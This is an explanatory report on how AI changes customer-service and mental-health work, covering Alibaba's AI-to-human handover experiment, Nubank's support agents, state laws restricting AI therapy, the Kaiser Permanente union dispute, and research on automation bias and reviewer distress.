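AI can be good at showing the right emotion, despite the low ratings. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments in which AI callers sought repayment of overdue loans without disclosing that they were AI. The AI callers displayed the emotions the job required more accurately than human employees did, but this brought in more money only when the emotion suited the situation.

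### Did workers give up on angry customers?

The researchers also used a language model to score the messages workers sent after taking over. Its scores agreed closely with those of trained human raters.

| After the handover | Technical alarm | Emotional alarm | Worker stepped in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
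| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers sent angry customers about 11% fewer messages than they sent after a technical alarm, and took the initiative less often. They showed little empathy in all three situations, and about the same amount in each, so they were no warmer to the customers who were most upset. On the empathy scale, 1 means a mechanical reply and 2 means general or templated sympathy.

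Wang and colleagues explain the lower effort as learned helplessness. They argue that the customer's anger has already hardened by the time the emotional alarm goes off, so the worker expects that nothing will help and stops trying, which makes the result worse.

But emotional handovers might have gone badly even if the workers had tried just as hard. The alarm selects customers who are already angry, but the matching uses only a customer's first message. Two people may both open with a polite question about a failed payment, and only one may later lose their temper. The matched chats therefore include many customers who stayed calm, and calm customers give better ratings whoever serves them. Angry customers may also be more likely to leave a rating. Customers rated 23% of the chats in this comparison and 15% to 17% in the other comparisons.

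The AI probably provoked some of the anger, since customers in emotional handovers had started out slightly calmer, on average, than those in technical ones. To estimate how much the AI contributed, the researchers could run the emotional alarm on transcripts of chats that staff handled from the start, and compare only those that would have triggered it with the emotional handovers.

The evidence for reduced effort is also weaker than it looks. The worker's share of exchanges was lower in the emotional chats mostly because the takeover came later. Workers had a little over five exchanges with the customer after either type of alarm, but the AI had already had about seven in the emotional chats and three in the technical ones. A later takeover also leaves the worker less to ask, which could lower the score for seeking information.

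Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe learned helplessness in animal experiments as the passivity and fear that follow an adverse event the animal can't control. Seligman and Maier originally thought animals learned that nothing they did made a difference. More recent brain research suggests instead that prolonged adverse experience produces passivity by itself unless the animal detects that it has some control.

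Neither version fits these workers well. Each supervisor had only about three emotional handovers in 17 days, and their ratings on other chats rose. They had been in the job for a year on average, so they could have become discouraged before they began supervising the AI, but then supervising it was not the cause. The researchers could check by comparing each worker's effort on their first and third emotional handovers. If effort was already low on the first, supervision did not teach them to give up.

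The pay rules offer a simpler explanation. Workers earned the same for an eligible AI chat whether it was easy or difficult, and apparently no more for a good rating. Ratings from their other customers did affect their bonus, so a worker with two of those customers waiting had a financial reason to finish an angry AI chat with as little work as possible. The same pay rule applied to all AI chats, so it can't by itself explain why workers tried harder after technical alarms, but technical problems may have been quicker to fix. Alibaba could test this explanation by paying a random half of its supervisors a bonus for difficult takeovers.

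Workers may also dislike helping people who are angry with them. *How employees respond to customer anger and sadness* reports that employees more readily made extra, gentler efforts for sad customers than for angry ones. Anger suggests that the customer blames the employee, and sadness that they want support. Many people who contact a crisis line are sad or frightened, so counsellors might not pull back from distressed callers as Taobao's workers seem to have done.

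### Taking over earlier

Emotional alarms tended to go off late in the chat, while technical alarms and workers' own interventions came earlier, when customers were less upset. Wang and colleagues conclude that taking over early limits the damage, because ratings fell by 0.524 when workers stepped in themselves, compared with 0.928 after an emotional alarm.

The ratings alone are poor evidence for this. They come from only 418 and 446 rated chats, and the difference between the two results could be chance. Workers also stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons, which the company's data don't separate. If 56% of these handovers were emotional and the rest technical, and ratings for each kind changed as much as they did after an alarm, the overall fall would have been about 0.52 even if the timing had no benefit.

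The other measures are more encouraging. The same mixture would have made chats about 37% longer and raised repeat contacts by 3.5 points. When workers stepped in first, chats were only 10% longer and repeat contacts seemed to fall. Taking over early may therefore help solve the customer's problem, although workers may also have picked chats they thought they could resolve.

Evidence from debt collection suggests that having a person take over from an AI later repairs some of the damage. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI callers were much less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay. Handing the calls to people six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. The study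 measured repayment rather than satisfaction, but it avoids the problem of workers choosing which cases to take.

Alibaba could make its emotional alarm more sensitive, but workers would then have to interrupt their other chats more often, sometimes for customers who were fine. As with a crisis line's AI, the best setting depends on how many people are free to respond. The company could find that setting by giving randomly chosen workers a more sensitive alarm.

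### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

The experiment tested only a mixed role, in which the same person supervised the AI and served other customers. Wang and colleagues compare this with using specialists who only supervise. Specialists might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated, which could exhaust them emotionally, and they might lose the skill and product knowledge that come from handling chats from start to finish. Workers in a mixed role keep their skills, but may be busy with another customer when an AI chat starts to go wrong.

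Based on the experiment's figures, 20 specialists could have covered all the AI chats if each could supervise as many chats as a worker normally handles. Each specialist would have had about 49 emotional handovers in 17 days instead of three, while the other 282 workers would have had none.

In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu says such workers would face "negative customer emotions all the time, and who wants that?" She suggests giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. Another option is to rotate the role. If 20 of the 302 workers supervised on any given day, each would do so about one day in fifteen. The day's supervisors could give the AI chats their full attention, and no worker would spend the whole month dealing with the angriest customers. Rotation might lose some specialist expertise, but it would protect workers' other skills.

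The researchers had detailed logs of the supervisors' clicks, typing and pauses, but nobody measured their strain, and there was no data on burnout scores, sick leave or resignations. People paid per chat may use the time saved by shorter chats to take more of them, so the shorter chats are not evidence of relief. Lower effort is not evidence of burnout either, since a worker may hold back to avoid exhaustion.

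Zhang and Narayandas did ask workers how they felt, in a field study at a meal delivery company. They found that AI improved the mood of those who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker performers, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. They think chat with AI made the rest of the job seem worse by comparison. Taobao's supervisors could have made a similar comparison between supervising the AI and handling their own chats, though mixing those tasks isn't the same as mixing channels. At the meal delivery company, AI also made very positive feelings less common, perhaps because the work had become less fulfilling. A company that tracked only how many workers were unhappy would miss this effect.

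### How far a 2024 system represents current ones

Alibaba built the AI in May 2024, and newer models handle routine service much better. *XYEval (2026)* reports that five newer models completed 81% to 97% of tasks for simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. They did worse when the customer proposed a wrong solution, completing only 42% to 64% of airline tasks. Real customers also insist on wrong solutions, and an AI that goes along with them may only delay their anger.

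AI has also improved in live conversations with customers. *Selling in the Wild (2026)*, a randomised field study of a sales AI trained on commercial conversations, found that the AI raised and resolved a customer's objection in 60% of conversations, compared with 57% for human staff. Complaints did not rise. However, hesitant shoppers are much easier to deal with than customers whose refunds have gone missing.

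The closest recent counterpart to the Taobao system is at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that the bank tested with real customers. The researchers, who work for Nubank, measured satisfaction by asking customers right after a contact whether they would recommend the service. In four areas, including card delivery and credit limits, the AI scored between 1 and 10 points below expert human staff. In debt management, where customers are behind on their loans, it scored 23.6 points below. The researchers consider this the hardest of the five areas.

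These gaps may understate the AI's disadvantage, because human staff get the customers it couldn't help. Gupta and colleagues point out that an AI's score can improve when it passes on difficult cases and frustrated people. Nubank added frustration detection and earlier handovers to its card-delivery AI, but that can't be the main reason its score rose, because the share of customers it served without a person went up by 29 points at the same time. Frustration detection can also help customers by getting upset people to a human sooner.

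Emotion is still hard to judge automatically. *Helping Customers in Distress (2026)* describes an AI that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right help. In tests, more than 90% of its handovers were correct, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. But automated scores of its conversations agreed with human ratings only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, and 76% to 92% of the time on more objective questions. An alarm that relies on similar judgements could miss many unhappy customers.

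Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that half thought generative AI made service easier, but 87% considered access to a human essential.

A current AI on Taobao would probably need far fewer technical handovers, so a larger share of the remaining ones would be emotional. In the experiment, 13% of all handovers followed an emotional alarm. If a better AI had avoided three-quarters of the technical ones and nothing else had changed, that share would have been 27%, but each worker would still have had only three emotional handovers in 17 days. However, Alibaba would have good reason to let a better AI handle more chats. If it handled ten times as many and annoyed customers at the same rate, each worker would have about 32 emotional handovers in that time. To keep the number at three, the AI would have to annoy customers only a tenth as often.

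## Laws and labour agreements that keep people in the work

Alibaba decided for itself which chats to give its AI and who would supervise them. Some legislatures and unions want to limit that freedom by reserving certain work for people or guaranteeing that a customer or patient can reach a person. Many of these rules make a worker responsible for the AI, but few give that worker the time or authority to supervise it properly.

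### What Illinois forbids and allows

In August 2025 Illinois restricted AI in therapy through the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, may not let AI do any of the following:

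- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy"
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Professionals may delegate scheduling, billing, record-keeping and the search for referrals to AI. An AI note-taker is therefore legal, but if it records or transcribes the session, the client must first receive written notice of its purpose and agree to the tool's use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. The professional keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" associated with the system.

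The act seems to rule out some tools that crisis lines have tried. It lets professionals use AI only for support that involves no therapeutic communication, so a licensed counsellor probably couldn't use an AI tool that drafts comforting replies, even if they approved every word. The ban on detecting mental states could also cover software that warns a therapist of suicidal language in a client's messages. A court might interpret both provisions less strictly.

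The act also exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that isn't presented as therapy. General chatbots such as ChatGPT may be exempt for the same reason, although far more people in distress use them. Physicians are excluded too. According to Travis Gilly's paper, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the act covers psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists.

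The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act and can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation (IDFPR, 2025). It relies on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. There are no widely reported fines so far, but the company behind the AI therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois in response to the law.

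### Nevada, Utah and the crisis protocols

Nevada and Utah acted slightly earlier than Illinois. Nevada's law focuses on what an AI claims to be and what its makers designed it to do, while Utah's law allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) compares these laws with the rules for companion chatbots, which people use for company or conversation. All five laws in the table were still in force in late 2026.

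| Law | Main rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and its operator may not sell users' health information | 7 May 2025 |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies may not present an AI as a therapist or program it to do a therapist's work; clinicians may not use AI in direct care | 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Licensed professionals must conduct therapy, with AI only in support | 1 August 2025 |
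| New York, companion law | Operators need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users they are talking to an AI | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Similar duties, plus extra protection for children | 1 January 2026 |

Nevada's maximum fine is $15,000 per violation and Utah's is $2,500. Utah requires chatbots to identify themselves before first use, after seven days without use and whenever the user asks. An operator that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence.

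Under the New York and California protocols, operators must refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but no one has to read the conversation or find out whether the user called. OpenAI goes further by having people review flagged conversations.

More states have since followed Illinois and Nevada. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but Tennessee's law only stops companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 903, that would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He did sign laws limiting the use of AI to dismiss, override or monitor workers, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson,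 2026).

### The right to reach a person in customer service

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make American businesses tell callers where the agent is and disclose any use of AI. Callers could then ask for a human in the United States. The Communications Workers of America, the union that NEDA's helpline associates joined, supports the bill. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

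Europe already has some binding rules. An EU directive that took effect in June 2026 lets people who buy financial services online ask for a person instead of a chatbot before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 bars large companies and providers of essential services from offering only automated service, and requires them to aim to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. They have until late December 2026 to comply.

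A right to speak to a human also changes the mix of contacts workers handle. In the earlier example of a 40-contact shift, the AI kept 24 ordinary contacts and left the worker with 16, of which 10 were distressing. If a quarter of those 24 customers insisted on a person, the worker would take 22 contacts, and the share that were distressing would fall from 62.5% to about 45%. But the worker would still handle all 10 distressing contacts and have less time to recover between them. A company that met a three-minute target without hiring more staff could easily make its agents' day worse.

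### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is a health insurer and care provider based in California. Its contract with 2,400 mental health workers in Northern California expired in September 2025. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, wants the next contract to promise that AI will only assist therapists. The union says Kaiser has resisted this (KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*). On 18 March 2026 the therapists went on strike for a day, joined by more than 23,000 nurses (Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026)).

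The most detailed allegations concern triage, the first decision about what care someone needs and how urgently. In July, NUHW (2026) complained to state and federal regulators that Kaiser had taken this work away from licensed clinicians. The table gives the union's account.

| | Clinicians, until 2023–24 | Clerks, since January 2024 | Online "E-Visit", since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 to 15 minutes | Usually under 3 minutes | Recommendation within seconds of finishing |
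| Who decides | A licensed therapist | A clerk following an algorithm | Software |
| Preparation | Graduate degree, licence, four weeks of initial training | Usually a high school diploma | None |

New triage clinicians took about a year to become fully competent. They listened for tone of voice and pace of speech, and could ask a parent about a child's sleep or habits. The E-Visit uses 15 multiple-choice questions, seven from the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, and eight from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire.

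The missing depression item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. On its opening page, Kaiser instead tells people who have thoughts of harming themselves to phone their local clinic. Researchers often use the eight-item version when nobody would be available to respond to the answer, which can be a good reason to leave the question out. But leaving it out makes patients responsible for recognising that they need urgent help, whereas the triage clinicians screened patients for self-harm.

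The omission can also change the severity rating. In one of the union's four tests, a depression score of 14 counted as "moderate", and the software recommended virtual therapy. Someone who also had thoughts of self-harm on "several days" would have scored 15, or "moderately severe", on the full questionnaire.

Kaiser disputes the union's conclusions. It told KQED that the E-Visit is one of several routes to care, that every screen shows a number for reaching a live person, and that clerks know how to escalate an emergency. It had earlier told Healthcare Brew (2025) that clerks only schedule appointments and that clinicians do all clinical assessments. In a message to staff, Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote that AI "does not make care decisions". It added that it had 25% more licensed mental health clinicians in the region than five years earlier, and had never laid any off there.

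Kaiser's statement about AI and the union's description of the E-Visit could both be true, because the software seems to add up scores and apply fixed cut-offs, which many people wouldn't call AI. The distinction makes little difference to a patient sent to the wrong service. A rule that covers only "AI" could miss other software that replaces the same human judgement.

The two sides also disagree about facts that regulators could check. Kaiser wrote in December 2025 that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and replies within four hours, but the union's testers received recommendations immediately. A clinician may have looked at the answers later, and Kaiser's records should show whether one did. Neither side is a neutral source, because the union filed its complaint during a contract dispute, a day before a public hearing that Kaiser declined to attend.

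Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker who usually meets patients about two weeks after triage, said their symptoms had become much more serious, according to Piedmont Exedra. If poor triage leaves patients who need urgent care waiting for routine appointments, it could harm them and make therapists' work more distressing. But this is one therapist's impression, and Kaiser's staffing figures don't address it. Neither side has published burnout scores from before and after the change.

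### The agreement with Kaiser's other unions

A different group of unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, settled an article on technology with Kaiser in August 2025. The Alliance represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance's *AI and Technology* (2025) calls compassion, human touch and "relational care" essential to good healthcare, and commits Kaiser to telling staff in good time about technology that affects their roles. Members ratified the contracts in spring 2026, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026).

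MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the agreement as the first by a major American healthcare employer to involve workers at every stage, from identifying a problem to designing the tool and training people to use it. Staff involved that early can point out that a tool will add checking work or remove a useful pause. They may have less influence once the employer has bought it.

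Kaiser offered NUHW a similar joint committee. According to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026), the committee would "help inform recommendations", which is weaker than the promise the union wanted. A committee could notice a bad tool early, but Kaiser could still introduce it. However, a promise not to replace therapists would not prevent Kaiser from using a tool that overloaded them without replacing any.

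The two sides entered mediation in August. In early September, San Francisco's supervisors were still urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). No settlement has been widely reported since.

### What the remaining roles require

These laws and agreements, and the services they affect, leave five main jobs for people. The table lists what someone would probably need in order to do each one well.

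| Role | Time | Training | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving drafts | Enough to compare each draft with the conversation | Regular practice without the AI, and knowledge of its usual errors | To reject drafts without a penalty for being slower |
| Taking over | Spare capacity when an alert arrives, and time to read what has happened | The full skills of the job | To step in early and fix the person's problem |
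| Reviewing flagged conversations | Limits on daily exposure, and breaks | Assessing risk, and recognising signs of trauma in oneself | To get help to the person and learn the outcome |
| Auditing quality | Hours away from live work | Knowledge of care and of statistics | To see all the records and suspend the tool |
| Carrying legal responsibility | Enough to check what they sign | Knowledge of the law and the tool's limits | To refuse the tool or switch it off |

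Illinois gives therapists the first and last of these jobs but guarantees them no time for either. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week and takes five minutes to check each AI-written note would spend just over two hours a week on checking. Kaiser's therapists in Southern California got only two hours a week for all their work between sessions until a strike raised it to five, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* (2025). A contract that protects such hours may improve oversight more than a law that requires approval.

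The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients, and requires organisations to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 for most of these systems.

### Responsibility without control

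In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine in an industrial plant or aircraft can be harder than doing the work. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. People are bad at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research showing that attention declines within about half an hour. Operators who rarely do the work also lose the skill and up-to-date knowledge of the situation that they need when the machine fails.

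The operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. Alibaba's supervisors each had only about three angry handovers in 17 days. A crisis counsellor whose AI needed help once a month would have even less practice at joining a conversation halfway through, and the outcome could be much worse if the conversation went wrong.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with having people approve a computer's decisions. If a company uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person can't properly check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A slight but consistent bias, like the one in Parker's example of AI notes for social workers, could look acceptable every time.

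In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but they had to take over suddenly, in confusing conditions, after automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

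A therapist in Illinois could end up in a similar position. The employer chooses the software, another company changes it, and the therapist answers for every output. The act reduces the danger by letting the state fine organisations as well as individuals. Making therapists responsible also gives them a strong reason to read the notes, since they could lose their licence. But this works only if they can refuse a tool they don't trust and have time to find its mistakes.

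### Does approval catch mistakes?

Research on automation bias suggests that knowledgeable people often approve bad advice. In "Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians" (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

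Experienced workers seem better at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A rule requiring human approval may therefore protect clients least when the approver is new to the work.

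Both studies involved diagnosis, where the researchers knew the right answer. Counsellors may miss more errors, because it is harder to tell when a sympathetic message is wrong, or fewer, because a client who feels misunderstood can say so. A service could measure this by occasionally putting known errors into practice drafts for simulated clients and counting how many its staff catch.

### The people who read what software flags

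Reviewing disturbing conversations resembles content moderation, in which people examine posts and videos that users or software have reported. Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators for "Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being" (2024) and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress and secondary trauma were higher among those who saw distressing material more often. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues and those who received feedback on the importance of their role.

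In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, The Guardian reported in December 2024. They were suing Facebook's parent company and its contractor, so they aren't a representative sample of moderators. They had also watched videos of killings and abuse, whereas people who review chatbot conversations mostly read text.

The survey can't prove that exposure caused the distress, but it supports two inexpensive precautions. Employers could limit how many flagged conversations a reviewer reads in a day and tell reviewers what happened afterwards whenever privacy allows.

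### When rules reduce access to care

The main argument against these rules is that many people can't get a human carer. For someone in Illinois who used Ash because they couldn't find or afford a therapist, the law removed one form of help without providing another. They can still use ChatGPT, which the act doesn't require to involve a professional, so the state may have moved some people from a chatbot designed for mental health to one that wasn't. Ash may still be unsafe or ineffective, but a fair assessment would compare it with what its users did after losing it, rather than with a good therapist.

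Keeping clinicians in triage also leaves them less time for therapy. NUHW says that thousands of patients go through Kaiser's new triage system each week. If 3,000 of them each spoke to a clinician for 12.5 minutes, the calls would take 625 hours, enough for 750 therapy sessions of 50 minutes. Kaiser could reasonably decide that patients with mild symptoms would rather have the sessions. But this supports automation only if Kaiser actually uses the time for therapy and the software sends people to the right place, because a patient who waits two weeks for the wrong appointment uses up a session and still needs another.

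Supporters of the rules reply that shortages are partly the employer's choice. State and federal regulators have investigated access to Kaiser's mental health care, and Kaiser has settled with them for over $231 million since 2023, according to KQED. Kaiser made $9.3 billion in 2025. An employer that can use software to manage a queue has less reason to hire people to shorten it. This argument is much weaker for a rural charity with a handful of volunteers, which may be unable to hire anyone.

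Rules could allow for this difference by requiring more human involvement where mistakes are most dangerous. A state could let a chatbot teach someone to sleep better, as Utah's approach would, and still require a clinician to assess anyone who mentions suicide. Researchers could measure the effect on access by comparing waiting times, use of general chatbots and contacts with 988 in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
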